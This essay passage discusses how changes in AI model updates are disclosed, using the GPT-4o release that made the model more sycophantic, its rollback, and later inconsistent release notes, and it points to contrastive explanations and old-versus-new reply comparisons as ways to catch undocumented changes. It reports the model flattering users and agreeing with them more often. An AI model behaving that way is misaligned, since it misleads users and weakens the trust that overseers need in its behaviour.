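A list of behavioural differences might have helped the testers name what bothered them, but it might not have stopped the release. The description "agrees with the user more often" doesn't establish whether the change is good, and the users in the trial had apparently enjoyed it. A good first impression was poor evidence about the update as a whole, as it was when people shown a favourable board accepted harmful updates to the ball-collecting agent.

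The April release note was short, but it differed from a contrastive explanation in Narayanan and colleagues' sense, which is computed from the old and new policies. Anything such an explanation leaves out has been checked to be the same as before. A release note covers only what the developers meant to change and what they happened to notice. Even if every sentence in the April note was true, a reader could not have foreseen the flattery from it. OpenAI had acknowledged part of the problem in August 2024, when it announced another GPT-4o update and wrote that communicating such changes was "an ongoing area of research in itself".

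After the rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It also said it would test for sycophancy, allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version early.

The release notes up to August 2026 are inconsistent in what they disclose. A June 2025 note on voice conversations included a warning about odd changes in pitch and unintended sounds resembling advertisements. But the 2026 notes on style changes to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 list improvements and no known limitations of the new style. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, and the notes contain no entry for that version's release.

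Developers can't announce a change they don't know about. A February 2026 note reported that a January update had unintentionally shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on its extended setting. Running the same prompts through the old and new versions before release could catch some such changes. Kempf and colleagues compared the two Gemini versions this way, using only the models' replies, and found previously undocumented differences.
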